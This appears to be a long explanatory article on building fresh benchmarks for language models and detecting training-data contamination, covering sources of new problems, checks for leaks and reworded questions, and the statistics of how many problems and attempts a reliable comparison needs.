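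The results are repeatable but hard to interpret. When the team generated the computer science questions 32 times from the same papers, one model's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of less than a point. But many of the models scored between 20% and 35%, and guessing would score about 25% on a sentence-ordering question with four options. Qwen3-14B scored only 4.7% in computer science, although the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 31.0%. Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens and accepted only exact matches, so the larger model probably reached the token limit or used the wrong format. The rankings correlate at 0.61 to 0.76 with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, so the questions do measure something useful. Still, a tester should read a model's output before concluding anything from a low score.

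### News, data and changed facts

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider range of recent material for its 1,000 questions, which are divided into 18 tasks. Models rewrite articles from *The Guardian* under rules such as a word limit, correct spelling mistakes that a program has inserted into arXiv abstracts, put shuffled film plots back in order and reformat tables from public data sites. Other tasks use recent mathematics contests and programming problems, some of them from LiveCodeBench. A program grades every answer, which keeps costs down but limits what the test can reward. For example, a story based on a news article gets full marks if it follows the instructions, even if it is badly written.

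In June 2024 the project's page, LiveBench (2024), announced that new questions would appear every month, replacing a sixth of the test each time, and that each new batch would stay private for a month. The paper includes models released in late November 2024, five months after the launch, but records only two updates. The first added 90 questions and the second replaced 132, whereas the plan implied more than 800 replacements in that time. White and colleagues report that the ranking of models barely changed between updates. The ranking would probably have been stable whatever the new questions were like, because about 87% or more of the test stayed the same each time. An announced schedule may not have been kept, so users of any rolling test should check when its current questions appeared.

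A recent source does not guarantee new content either, since a news article published today may mostly repeat facts from years ago. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the fact itself to be new. Its program finds facts that changed after a model's training cutoff by searching Wikidata, a public database that records when facts start and stop being true. For example, the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023. The program fills in a template to ask which team Messi plays for and attaches a version of the Wikipedia article edited after the move. It can make the question harder by asking who coaches that team or by adding irrelevant articles.

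Human checkers found about 97% of the answers correct, and updating the test requires only a fresh copy of the database. The questions may not be new to a model, though, because people often write about a change before it takes effect. Messi announced the move in June 2023, more than a month before the start date in Wikidata, so training data collected up to the end of June could include it. The questions are also fairly easy. The attached article contains the answer, and in the published example, where the answer is a football club, one of the wrong options is "Prime Minister of Romania". The method suits tests of whether a model will answer from a document rather than from outdated training data. It doesn't help in mathematics, where a new problem can rely entirely on old facts.

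### Software problems

Public software projects produce new problems all the time. A user reports a bug, and a developer fixes it and often adds tests to confirm that the fix works. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automatically collects these reports and fixes, sets up each project so that its code runs, and checks that the tests work. The researchers used it to gather more than 21,000 Python programming tasks for training and testing models.

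The public ranking uses a smaller, more recent selection. The leaderboard's February 2026 set contains 57 problems from 46 projects (SWE-rebench, 2026). AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports another 110 covering March, April and part of May, when the maintainers moved from small monthly sets to larger batches. That is roughly 40 to 50 problems a month. By late June the total was 860 (Andriushchenko, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, 2026). Running a model on the February set cost between 8 cents and $4.91 per problem. A similar project, SWE-bench-Live (2025), also planned monthly updates and had 1,565 tasks by June 2025.

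Tasks collected automatically can have faulty tests. OpenAI found hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified that required a function name the bug report didn't mention. SWE-rebench now supplies the names and descriptions of such functions for some tasks, which is fairer but also tells the model part of the solution. Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review AI-written fixes that passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

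METR found less evidence of tests that are too strict. Maintainers reviewed 31 fixes for 27 bug reports, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those reports. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 19%, so the finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's.

These benchmarks are biased towards public Python projects with good automated tests and bugs that such tests can detect. The developers' fixes are also online by the time anyone uses the problems. SWE-rebench therefore turns off web search for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A third agent, Junie, had no such setting, so the team checked by hand that it hadn't searched beyond the original project.

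### Problems written to order and kept private

Commissioning problems lets the tester choose the subject and difficulty, but it is expensive, even for grade-school problems like those in GSM1k. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in dozens of subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors. Balunovic and colleagues also object that the makers of a private test may give only some developers access.

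Another option is to license material that already exists but has never been public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents programming tasks from the private code of real companies, such as calculating taxes or moving customers to a new system. These tasks are closer to what many businesses want from a coding model than fixing bugs in public projects. But there are only ten of them. Specific Labs ran each of eight combinations of model and software eight times on each task, so the top score of 38.8% means about 31 successes in 80 attempts. Repeating the tasks shows how consistently a model solves them, but gives little evidence of how it would do on another company's code.

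Private problems reflect the people who supply them. Prizes attract experts who enjoy writing difficult puzzles, and companies license only code they are willing to share. A tester can reduce the bias toward difficult puzzles by telling writers which skills to cover, if someone then checks that the problems cover them.

### Problems generated from a template

A program can keep producing new problems by changing the details of a fixed pattern. One LiveBench task is a logic puzzle about people standing in a line, each with a food, a nationality and a hobby. Clues such as "the person that likes garlic is on the far left" leave only one possible arrangement. With three people there are 216 arrangements, few enough for a program to check them all and confirm the answer. Making another puzzle takes almost no work, and adding people or clues makes the puzzle harder.

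All these puzzles call for the same method, however many the program produces. LiveBench also generates ten types of mathematics exercise. If a model solves every exercise of the types it has mastered and none of the others, a thousand exercises would show how many types it has mastered. They would be no better evidence of its general mathematical ability than ten exercises, one of each type. A tester who needs more variety has to write more templates by hand. White and colleagues also point out that changing only the numbers in old problems does not make a test harder.

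Developers can also use a public generator to produce practice material, so new random numbers prevent a model from recalling answers but don't rule out practice on the same kind of problem. Inventing the rules of a whole game avoids some of the advantage from practice, but takes much more work.

### Predicting newly published text

The last approach needs no questions or answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a tester can give it a newly published text and measure how well it predicts what comes next. *Uncheatable Eval* expresses this as a compression rate. A token to which the model gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 10 bits for a probability of 1 in 1,024. If a text of n bytes costs B bits in total, then

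compression rate = 100 × B / (8n),

because each byte normally takes up 8 bits. A text of 1,000 bytes that costs 480 bits has a rate of 6%, and a lower rate means better prediction.

The July 2026 edition has 7,000 passages, 500 in each of 14 categories that include news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code. A program removes near-duplicates and damaged text and shortens the passages so that every model can process them. Of the 80 models tested, Gemma-4-31B had the best (lowest) overall rate at 6.00%, ahead of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base at 6.24%. Qwen did better on mathematics papers, at 5.78% to Gemma's 5.98%, so the ranking depends partly on how much of each kind of text the test includes.

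Models that predicted technical text better also tended to do better on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between compression rate and MMLU score (negative because lower compression rates are better). This is weaker support for compression as a measure than it seems, because model size alone accounts for 91.5% of the differences in overall compression rate. The models range from about half a billion to 36 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and larger models also tend to know more. The two measures would therefore be correlated even if compression were useless for comparing models of similar size.

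The method works only for base models and requires access to their probabilities, which rules out most commercial assistants. It doesn't show whether a model can follow instructions or solve a multi-step problem. Recent text may also include passages written by AI systems, which could be unusually easy for a related model to predict. Still, this is probably the cheapest fresh test available to a developer comparing early versions of its own models.

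### The sources compared

| Source | Grading | Supply of new problems | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | Parser, or human markers for proofs | 162 in MathArena's first version, mostly from February to July | Checking, and marking proofs | Short puzzles in a familiar style |
| Questions drafted from papers | Parser and model judge | About 30 a month | Expert review | Results with a short answer |
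| Passages from papers | Automatic multiple choice | Thousands every six months | Running the models | Reading skill, and obeying the answer format |
| News and public data | Automatic rules | 222 in LiveBench's first two updates | Regular maintenance | Tasks that a program can grade |
| Changed facts | Matching a known answer | As many as the database records | Very little | Looking up simple facts |
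| Software bugs | The project's own tests | Roughly 40 to 50 a month in early 2026 | Running agents and repairing tests | Public Python projects |
| Commissioned or licensed problems | Whatever the tester chooses | As many as the budget allows | Writers, experts or licences | The suppliers' interests |
| Templates | Exact, by program | Unlimited | Writing each template | A few repeated methods |
| New text to predict | Compression rate | 7,000 passages in July 2026 | Running the models | Prediction instead of problem solving |

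## Checking that the problems are new, and keeping them so

A recent date shows only when a problem appeared in its present form. The idea may be older, or the model may have had a way to look up the answer. A problem dated after a model's training cutoff can still reach the model in at least five ways, and each needs its own check.

| How the model could know the problem | Check |
|---|---|
| An older near-copy is online | Search for the underlying question as well as the wording, and have a person compare the results |
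| The setter reused an old question | Compare the problem with the setter's past papers and practice material |
| The training data run later than the tester thinks | Use the latest date the developer gives for any of the data, or the model's release date if it gives none |
| The model searches the web during the test | Turn search off and log every request the model makes to a tool |
| The developer kept the problem from an earlier test | Treat every problem sent to a developer's servers as known to its later models |

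### Near-copies and reused questions

Balunovic and colleagues looked for near-copies of the 2025 problems from two American high-school contests, AIME and HMMT. They used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. They list similar questions for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems, mostly from question-and-answer sites.

A search for the exact wording would miss many of these. The first AIME problem is to find the number bases in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7, and someone on Quora had already asked when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Both questions have the same solution: 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. A model that has memorized the Quora answer only has to rewrite the numerals in terms of b to use it.

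Balunovic and colleagues think the overlaps don't affect their overall results, because most of the affected problems are easy. That is reasonable for strong models. If a model would solve 95% of the eight AIME problems without having seen them, recalling all eight adds 1.3 points to its score. A model that would solve only half of them could gain 13 points, so anyone comparing weaker models should also report scores without those eight.

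Outsiders find it harder to detect questions that an exam's own setters have reused. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, gave six models a contamination quiz on the 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions of the Polish final exams for medical and dental graduates. In this quiz, a model has to pick out each question's original wording from close variants, and the researchers use its choices to estimate what share of the questions it has seen. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimate was 17.5% to 18% for the 2015 questions and 13.5% to 18% for the 2026 questions.

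But Llama 3.3's training cutoff is December 2023, so its training data cannot include the 2026 exams. Either those exams repeat older questions, or the quiz gives estimates of this size even for text a model has never seen. Comparing the 2026 exams with earlier ones would help show which explanation is right. Lasik and colleagues argue that real contamination would have produced much lower figures for 2026, and conclude that there is little of it. Their argument is persuasive only if the quiz can detect exposure when it exists.

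They also searched the web for the questions and found few from the graduate exams and none from the specialist exams for doctors, although the Polish exam centre had made the questions public. Failing to find a question online is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the training data.

### Cutoffs, web search and earlier tests

LiveCodeBench, a rolling programming test that began in 2024, uses a model's release date when the developer states no training cutoff. This is safe if the model stays fixed after release, but it excludes usable problems that appeared between the real cutoff and the release. A commercial model can also change after release while keeping its name, so the tester should record the exact version tested.

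When a test compares several models, all the problems must come from after the latest of their cutoffs. Jain and colleagues didn't follow this rule strictly in their main comparisons. They used problems from September 2023 onward to avoid those that a DeepSeek model had probably seen, but they give GPT-4o's cutoff as November 2023, so GPT-4o could have seen some of the problems.

Web search is easier to control. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) turned off all tools and logged the number of tool requests, which was zero throughout. Fifteen answers from two Claude models contained text that looked like a tool request, but no program acted on it. A tester who sees such text should check the log before concluding that the model searched.

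Testers can't tell from their own logs whether a search happened on the developer's servers. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind GSM1k, addressed this in *Test of Time* by including DeepSeek and Llama models, which other companies can run because the weights are public. These models showed much the same trends as the commercial ones, which makes hidden search an unlikely explanation for the results. A tester can measure how much search would add to a score by running the same problems with search on and off.

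Leaks through earlier tests are the hardest to check for, because a tester can't see what a developer keeps. Balunovic and colleagues run each model once per contest, a few hours to a few days after the contest ends. They acknowledge that a developer could in theory update a commercial model in that time, but point out that training on new data takes much longer. Testing quickly protects only the first round, though. By the time the next generation of models arrives, the developer may have the problems from its own records, even if nobody has published them. Those records would lack the official answers, but a developer can often work them out.

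A contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions helps if the tester trusts the developer to honour it. If a model's weights are public, the tester can run it on private computers without sending the questions to the developer.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

A tester with dated problems can also look for signs of exposure in the scores. LiveCodeBench is the clearest example. Jain and colleagues collected problems from programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and recorded the date of each contest. They had each model write ten programs per problem and calculated the share that passed all the tests. They plotted a model's accuracy by contest date and compared the results before and after the model's cutoff.

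Several models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after their cutoffs. The accuracy of a DeepSeek coding model fell after August 2023, just before the model's release, and GPT-4o's fell around its cutoff later that year. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of the problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones. If the two groups were equally difficult, recalling about 11% of the older problems and solving 28.3% of the rest would account for Codestral's higher score on the older group.

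A fall between two neighbouring periods means little by itself. Each two-month window had about 40 LeetCode problems, so a model with a constant 50% chance of solving each one could easily score 15 points lower in one window than in the one before. Running the model ten times on each problem doesn't remove this uncertainty, because a window can happen to contain hard problems. The base version of the DeepSeek model scored about 60% on the May 2023 problems and about 0% on those from September. That fall is far too large to be chance alone, but a true accuracy of zero is also unlikely, so the September problems were probably hard for the model as well as new.

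Comparing several models gives better evidence. Accuracy fell at different times, close to each affected model's own cutoff or release, and GPT-4 Turbo's showed no significant change over the months. If the problems had simply become harder, all the models should have started to do worse at about the same time. Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly steady for all the models. Most likely, some models had trained on LeetCode problems but on few from AtCoder.

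The evidence on Claude 3 is unclear because the paper reports a stark fall after April 2024 in one place and no significant variation over the months in another.

### When the fall disappears

A fall in scores after the cutoff can be a sign of exposure, but the lack of a fall doesn't show that a test is clean. In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions based on theorems in the papers, each with a single answer that takes more than five steps to reach. Automatic filtering and a manual check left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers, spread fairly evenly over the months.

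They tested eight models, two from each of four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. On average, the models did slightly better, by 2.19 points, on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs. One might expect the opposite, since arXiv papers are a common source of training data.

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78 points for this rise. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 results (eight models in two subjects) as independent, although all eight models answered the same questions. The rise came mostly from physics, where it averaged 3.6 points. In mathematics it averaged 0.8 points, and two of the eight models did worse.

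The team then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing important terms from paper abstracts. On abstracts from RealMath, an earlier test built from math papers, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after their cutoffs. On abstracts from the team's own collection, three other models scored only 0.7 to 2.3 points lower. These smaller drops could be due to chance, since the team used 400 papers with five blanks each. But the same three models had scored about 3 points higher after their cutoffs on the questions that o4-mini wrote, so the form of the question seems to matter.

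Zhang and colleagues also had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the method needed to solve them. In one example, the task of finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became finding two weights in a list whose total matches a given value. o4-mini also changed the values in the test cases. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both done worse on original problems published after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, but neither showed a clear drop after its cutoff on the reworded problems.

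#### Does rewording block recall or change the difficulty?

Zhang and colleagues believe that rewording keeps a model from recognising what it saw in training. They tested this on OLMo 2, whose training data are public, using 40 papers they knew were in the data. For each paper, they wrote a fill-in-the-blank question and had a model write another. They then estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced OLMo's answer to each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the model-written ones.

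This result fits their explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. A fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract, so the method may rank the source paper highly just because the two texts are similar. The experiment still shows that a question can come from a paper in the training data and show little sign of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against treating the lack of a fall in scores as proof that a test is clean.

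The other possibility is that rewriting changes how hard the questions are. Lasik and colleagues changed the format of Polish exam questions, for example by replacing the correct option with "None of the answers is correct" or by asking for every true statement in a list. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones, far more than the contamination quiz could explain. These changes were much larger than swapping "numbers" for "weights", but they show that a model can do worse on a rewritten question without having memorised the original.

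Problems from after the cutoff can help distinguish the two explanations, because a model can't recall them in either the original or the reworded version. Suppose a model solves 60% of the older problems and 45% of the newer ones in their original wording. If rewording only blocks recall, its score on the older problems should drop to about 45% and its score on the newer ones should stay the same. If both scores are 60% after rewording, the rewording must have made the newer problems easier. Zhang and colleagues show their LiveCodeBench results in monthly charts and don't report these averages, so their experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

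The questions based on papers must also have changed in difficulty over time, unless the rise of 2.19 points was chance. Exposure to older papers can only raise scores on the older questions, so it can't explain higher scores on the newer ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that arXiv may now contain more trivial papers, which would lead to easier questions. If so, the easier questions could offset a real effect of exposure. For example, if the newer questions were 5 points easier and exposure added 3 points to scores on the older ones, scores would rise by 2 points.

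### Telling exposure from harder problems

Sharma and colleagues had the opposite difficulty. They built Puzzling-Bench from 23,777 puzzles on Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post riddles, ciphers and logic problems. They tested nine models on 255 of them, including 56 posted in May and June 2026. All nine models did worse on these 56 than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier.

| Model | 2020 or earlier (%) | May–June 2026 (%) | Fall (points) | Cutoff before May 2026? |
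|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.7 | 66.7 | 10.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.6 | 56.0 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 10.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3 | 53.6 | 7.7 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.9 | 36.5 | 18.4 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.6 | 19.6 | 10.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 60.7 | 6.0 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.7 | 33.9 | 15.8 | No |
| Grok 4.7 | 56.5 | 32.0 | 24.5 | No |

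Exposure to the older puzzles is probably not the main reason scores fell on the new ones. The three models with cutoffs in June 2026 may have seen the new puzzles too, but their scores fell by an average of 15 points, compared with 11 for GPT-6.1 Sol and the five other models with earlier cutoffs. If exposure were the main cause, these three should have fallen less.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that they can't separate exposure from a change in difficulty. With only 56 new puzzles, just the three largest falls are more than twice their standard error, and two of those belong to models with June cutoffs. The team also didn't check whether any new puzzles were variants of older ones. Such variants could make the falls look smaller than they should.

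How long a puzzle had been on the site could also affect the comparison. Sharma and colleagues kept only puzzles with an answer that the puzzle's author had accepted. The newest puzzles had at most two months to get one, while the oldest had years, so this rule probably favours easier puzzles among the new ones. That makes greater difficulty a slightly less likely explanation for the falls in scores, but puzzle writers' habits may have changed in other ways since 2020.

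The same study includes a more direct check for recall. The team gave two models the text of 100 puzzles but withheld the images that came with them. A model that remembered the old puzzles should have done better on those than on the new ones. GPT-6.1 Sol got 25.5% of the oldest puzzles right and 31.6% of those from after its cutoff, so there is no sign of recall. The set had only 20 new puzzles, so the check would have missed a small effect. The method is still useful because it assumes only that the old and new puzzles are about equally easy to guess from the text, not that they are equally hard to solve with the image.

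Larger sets don't solve the problem unless their dates match the models' cutoffs. For *DSEffi-Bench*, Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 data-science programming tasks from questions posted on the programming site Stack Overflow between 2021 and 2025. They rewrote the questions to reduce the risk of contamination, but acknowledge that models may still have seen the originals. For one experiment they set aside the newest tasks for each programming library, 304 in all. GPT-5.4 solved 63.5% of these and 66.9% of the full set, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63.5% and 61.3%. Chance could account for both differences. Even a larger difference would be hard to interpret, because the tasks were split only by the order of the posts, without regard to when each model's training data ended.

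Testers can learn more by choosing models with different training cutoffs in advance. Suppose model A's training data end in January and model B's end in June, and both attempt problems from December and April. B could have seen both groups, so a fall in its score from December to April suggests that the April problems are harder. If B's score falls by 5 points and A's by 15, the extra 10 points may be due to A's exposure to the December problems. This assumes that harder problems would have lowered both scores equally, which is more plausible if the two models are about equally strong.

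### Using people's results to adjust for difficulty

Human scores give another measure of difficulty, because contestants haven't seen the questions before the exam. Balunovic and colleagues used these scores to compare models' results on AIME 2024, which was online before many of the models finished training, with their results on AIME 2025.

They matched the two years by contestants' rank. Suppose the contestant who beat 90% of the field scored 60% in 2024, and the one with the same rank scored 50% in 2025. A model that scores 50% on the 2025 problems should score about 60% on the 2024 problems. If it scores 75% on the 2024 problems instead, the difference in difficulty explains 10 of the 25 points between its two results, and the other 15 need another explanation.

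Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicts. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model that solved 33.3% of the 2025 problems, beat its prediction by about 40 points. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues attribute this to HMMT being less well known and so less likely to appear in training data. The smaller gaps also make it less likely that the method itself produces large ones.

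An excess of 10 points for a single model isn't strong evidence, because AIME has only 30 problems a year. MathArena's margin of error for a model that scores around 50% is about 9 points either way, which is an underestimate because it treats four attempts at the same problem as four separate problems. A gap of 40 points is much too large for this kind of error to explain. Many models had gaps in the same direction, which is further evidence, but weaker than it seems, because they were all tested on the same two sets of problems. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than people, all the models would have benefited.

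Some of the excess may also come from developers using AIME 2024 scores to choose between versions of a model. So, as with GSM8K, the size of the gap doesn't show how many problems a model memorised.

The method needs results from a large group of people who are similar from year to year, and many sources of problems don't have such results. MathArena had no human results for two of its four contests with numerical answers. Another option is to estimate difficulty statistically from many models' answers, although exposure can distort those estimates too.

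### Secrecy and release

Publishing the problems lets outsiders check them but makes them available for training. MathArena publishes its problems, code and every model's answers, with the contest organisers' permission. Anyone can check the grading or look for near-copies. The paper credits Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who isn't one of its authors, with reporting two of the eight near-copies it lists for AIME. Once published, the problems are reliably new only for models that already exist, so MathArena's leaderboard marks every model released after a contest.

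A private set can last longer, but outsiders have to trust its makers about the quality of the problems, the accuracy of the grading and who has seen the questions. Balunovic and colleagues point out that the makers of FrontierMath, a private set of very hard mathematics problems, gave certain organisations access.

GSM1k's makers promised to release its problems later. Delayed release is a compromise, but by the time outsiders see the problems, they may no longer be able to repeat the test. When Zhang and colleagues returned to LiveCodeBench, they couldn't retest Gemini 1.5 or DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model because the developers had retired both. A tester who plans to publish later should therefore save all the models' answers so that others can at least regrade them.

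The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the problem file before the test, to prove later that the problems didn't change. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. Once the problems are public, anyone can recalculate the code and compare it with the published one. A match doesn't prove that the reported answers came from the model, or that nobody saw the problems early.

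A tester can detect leaks by keeping some problems in reserve. Suppose the tester writes 500 problems, holds back 100 chosen at random, and tests models on the other 400. If a later model is tested on all 500 and does much better on the 400 used problems than on the reserve, the used ones have probably leaked. Because the reserve was chosen at random, the two groups should be about equally difficult, which avoids the main weakness of comparing old problems with new ones.

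A reserve of this size can reveal only a large leak. For a model that scores around 80%, a gap of up to about 9 points could be due to chance. Outsiders also have to trust the tester's claim that the reserve was unused, unless an independent organisation holds it. Running the check on a commercial model sends the reserve problems to its developer, so the tester needs new ones before testing that developer's next model.

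## Choosing how many problems and how many attempts

Most tests built on fresh problems are small, often with only about 30. With so few, luck alone can move a model's score by ten points, so testers should work out how many problems they need to compare models before paying for them.

### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model would solve a share p of all problems of a certain kind. If it makes one attempt at each of n unrelated problems of that kind, the standard error of its score is

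SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the typical distance between a model's score on n problems and its true solve rate, p. For a model that scores 90% on a 30-problem contest, it is √(0.9 × 0.1/30), or about 5.5 percentage points. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 11 points here. Because n is under a square root, halving the range takes four times as many problems.

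The range for this model runs from 79% to an impossible 101%, because the formula is a poor approximation near 100%. For a model that solves all 30 problems, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated tests of 100 problems and found that its 95% ranges contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy that could easily have produced the observed score. The Wilson interval is 74% to 97% for 27 right answers out of 30, and 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30, so a perfect score is compatible with a model that fails one problem in ten.

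### Luck in the problems and luck in the answers

Some of the luck comes from which problems are in the set, and some from how the model happens to answer them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If the model makes K attempts at each problem, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

(V + W/K)/n,

where V measures how much the model's chance of success varies from problem to problem, and W measures how much its answers to the same problem vary. More attempts shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. Four attempts then halve the variance, and even an unlimited number would leave a third of it. For a model that averages 50%, the 95% ranges are:

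| Problems | One attempt | Four attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17.9 points | ±12.7 | ±10.3 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±6.9 | ±5.7 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±3.5 | ±2.8 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.2 | ±1.8 |

A hundred problems attempted once give a slightly more precise score than 30 problems attempted any number of times. But attempts are usually much cheaper than problems. Running GPT-5 on a contest cost Balunovic and colleagues about $5, or at most 15 cents an answer, while each commissioned problem in GSM1k cost $149. A tester who has to buy problems should therefore run the model several times on each one. If the problems are free and the model is expensive to run, adding problems is better than repeating attempts.

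Chance can change a model's score a lot on a small set of problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs for nine models, each run 20 times on sets that included the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The upper figure is probably the full range of scores, because independent answers to 30 problems can't give a standard deviation much above 9 points. Averaging over several attempts reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model averaged 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on the same contest in three separate rounds of eight attempts.

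Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to get rid of this variation. At a temperature of zero, a model that was right 60% of the time on a true-or-false question is always right, and one that was right 40% of the time is always wrong. The score no longer changes between runs, but it depends more on which questions are in the set, and in Miller's example V triples.

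MathArena calculates its ranges as if a model's four attempts at a problem were attempts at four separate problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that in simulated reruns on the same problems, the 95% ranges contained the model's true average about 96% of the time. The ranges are therefore reliable for a model's performance on that contest, but too narrow for its performance on similar contests. For a model that averages 50% on 30 problems, they extend about 9 points either way, compared with 12.7 in the table.

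*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and warns that two models can differ clearly in the first but not in the second. Benchmark accuracy is enough if only the exact problems in the test matter, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Users of a rolling test set usually want generalized accuracy, because next year's problems will be different.

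### Giving both models the same problems

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model with a true accuracy of 90% can be told apart from one with 85%. A common standard is a 5% significance level with 80% power. This means that the test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and detects a real 5-point difference 80% of the time. To count as significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to pass that mark, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. The number of problems is therefore

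n = 2.80² × v/0.05²,

where v is the variance of the difference between the models on a single problem.

If each model gets its own set of problems, the variances add, so v = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2175. This gives n = 683, or about 680 problems per model and about 1,360 in total.

Now suppose both models attempt the same problems, once each. Both are right on 82% of them, both are wrong on 7%, only the stronger model is right on 8%, and only the weaker is right on 3%. The difference between their scores on a problem is 1, −1 or 0, so v is 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05² = 0.1075, and n is 338. About 340 shared problems can therefore replace 1,360 separate ones. At GSM1k's price, they would cost about $51,000 instead of $203,000.

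The variance falls because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same problems. If their successes were unrelated, the stronger model would be the only one to solve 13.5% of the problems, and the weaker would be the only one to solve 8.5%. The test would then need 680 problems again, though both models could still attempt the same ones.

Real models do tend to agree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one attempt per problem, the standard error of the difference between two models on the same problems is usually about the same as that of one model's score. If two models both score about 80% on the same 400 problems, the standard error of the gap is therefore probably about 2 points, and a gap under 4 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

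Repeated attempts also help more when both models answer the same problems. Comparing scores problem by problem cancels out the shared difficulty, and much of the remaining variation comes from the models' answers, which averaging over attempts can reduce. In Wang's example, based on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the tester compares single-attempt scores without matching them by problem. Either matching or averaging lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

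If two models make one attempt at each problem, a single contest can detect only large differences between them. Problems that both solve or both miss don't help to separate them. If the models are equally good, each remaining problem is equally likely to favour either one. Five such problems would all favour the same model 6.3% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. A significant result at the 5% level therefore requires a lead of at least six problems, or 20 points in a 30-problem contest.

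MathArena uses a permutation test, a related method that also works with repeated attempts. The test randomly swaps two models' results many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Balunovic and colleagues use the results to give each model a range of possible ranks. Comparing many models is also likely to produce some false alarms. Among ten equally good models, about two of the 45 pairs would differ significantly by chance.

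Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The example mistakenly reduces the variance by only a third, when a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores should halve it. Correcting this lowers the number to about 730, which is still far more than most rolling sets have.

### Related problems count for less

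These formulas assume that the problems are independent. Ten questions about one passage are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller reports the effect for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error is 0.44 points if the questions are treated as independent, but 1.34 points after accounting for shared passages, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

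If problems come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation r, then n problems give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) unrelated ones. For example, 100 problems made from 20 templates, five from each, with a correlation of 0.5, give about as much information as 33 unrelated problems. The same formula applies to bug reports from one software project or several questions drafted from one paper.

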